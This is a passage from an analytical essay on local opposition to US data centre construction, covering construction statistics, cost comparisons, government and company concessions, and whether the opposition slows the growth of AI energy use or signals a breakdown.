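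A better comparison is with the full cost of the projects that went ahead. *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), by the data company Cleanview, uses satellite images to track more than a thousand American data centres. Cleanview estimates that those started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. By this measure, opponents stopped roughly $1 of investment for every $4 that went ahead, or somewhat less if some cancelled projects moved elsewhere.

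The satellite images show a slowdown. Developers began work on 8.4 GW of capacity between July and September, 28% less than in the previous three months. But that was 55% more than a year earlier, and October was the second-biggest month on record. In November 58 GW was under construction in the United States, almost as much as the 65 GW already in operation. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that the 300 or so local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW due to open by 2027.

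That last figure seems inconsistent with hundreds of billions of dollars in cancellations. The likely explanation is that opponents usually defeat a project before it gets permits, and many local bans cover places where nobody had yet planned to build. Opposition therefore affects construction only after a delay, and most of its effect may still be to come. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and Cleanview calculates that these states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity.

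Other causes of delay make the effect of local opposition harder to isolate. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* reports that Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 to open on time. Shortages of turbines and transformers would cause many of those delays even without local opposition.

### What governments and companies offered

Most official responses are meant to make data centres pay for the burdens they impose. In July a committee of the US House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. Hochul has told New York's regulators to consider making data centres pay more for electricity or supply their own. According to National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* (2026), the state has also proposed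 that developers contribute $1 million to the host community for each megawatt of demand.

That would be $1 billion for a 1 GW data centre. Such a facility costs between $35 billion and $50 billion including its AI chips, so the contribution would add only 2% to 3% to the cost. If residents mainly want lower bills and better services, companies can easily afford to satisfy them.

Some residents oppose data centers even when developers offer them money. UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed* quotes an opponent who says that developers offered $10,000 to each household near one proposed site, and that some of her neighbours thought it too little for what they would lose. President Trump has urged developers to pay local people a "dividend".

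Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. After residents objected, it agreed never to build data centres on the land and to use most of it for housing and other development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. Loudoun's existing data centres provide about 39% of the county's budget, so even people who gain a great deal from the industry may decide they have enough of it.

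A data centre that generates its own power with gas turbines needn't raise its neighbours' electricity bills, but the turbines make noise and pollute the air. Residents' groups in Memphis, Tennessee, have fought Elon Musk's company xAI over pollution from its data centre.

### A brake or an early breakdown

The more hopeful interpretation is that opposition could slow the growth of AI's resource use. In the simulations of overshoot, output falls when people respond to a shortage too late, but public opposition to AI has emerged while data centres still use less than 2% of the world's electricity. If opposition cut the growth of a machine-run economy's energy use from 30% a year to 15%, a tenfold increase would take about sixteen years instead of nine. That would give governments more time to build cleaner supplies or agree on limits.

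Local opponents respond to what they can see, hear or find on their electricity bills, which is a poor measure of whether a resource is running out. A town that caps each data centre at 25 megawatts doesn't limit how many get built elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, partly because their largest projects face delays. Rules that push companies to generate their own power may protect households but still increase total gas use. To prevent overshoot, somebody would have to turn these local refusals into a limit on total use, and no government has done so yet.

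The case for an early breakdown rests partly on a few violent attacks. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". A few days later a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Such attacks are rare compared with the hundreds of campaigns that used petitions, hearings and votes. People in those campaigns were still relying on their institutions to respond, and when they won, councils changed their plans and companies mostly went elsewhere.

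That could change if courts or the federal government overrode hundreds of local decisions, because opponents would have fewer peaceful ways to get what they want. Some developers have gone to federal court to challenge towns that rejected them, and a Pennsylvania congressman has introduced a bill to protect towns from such lawsuits. Widespread sabotage, or local officials refusing to obey the courts, would be much stronger evidence of breakdown than a developer losing a planning vote.

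Even a complete halt to new data centres would leave existing ones running, so it couldn't by itself make output fall. State laws often protect projects that already have approval, and according to the National Law Review, their owners should be able to charge higher rents as new capacity becomes scarce. Opposition has also reached this level before most Americans have lost any income to AI, so their anger about bills, water and noise is weak evidence of what they would do if they lost their wages.
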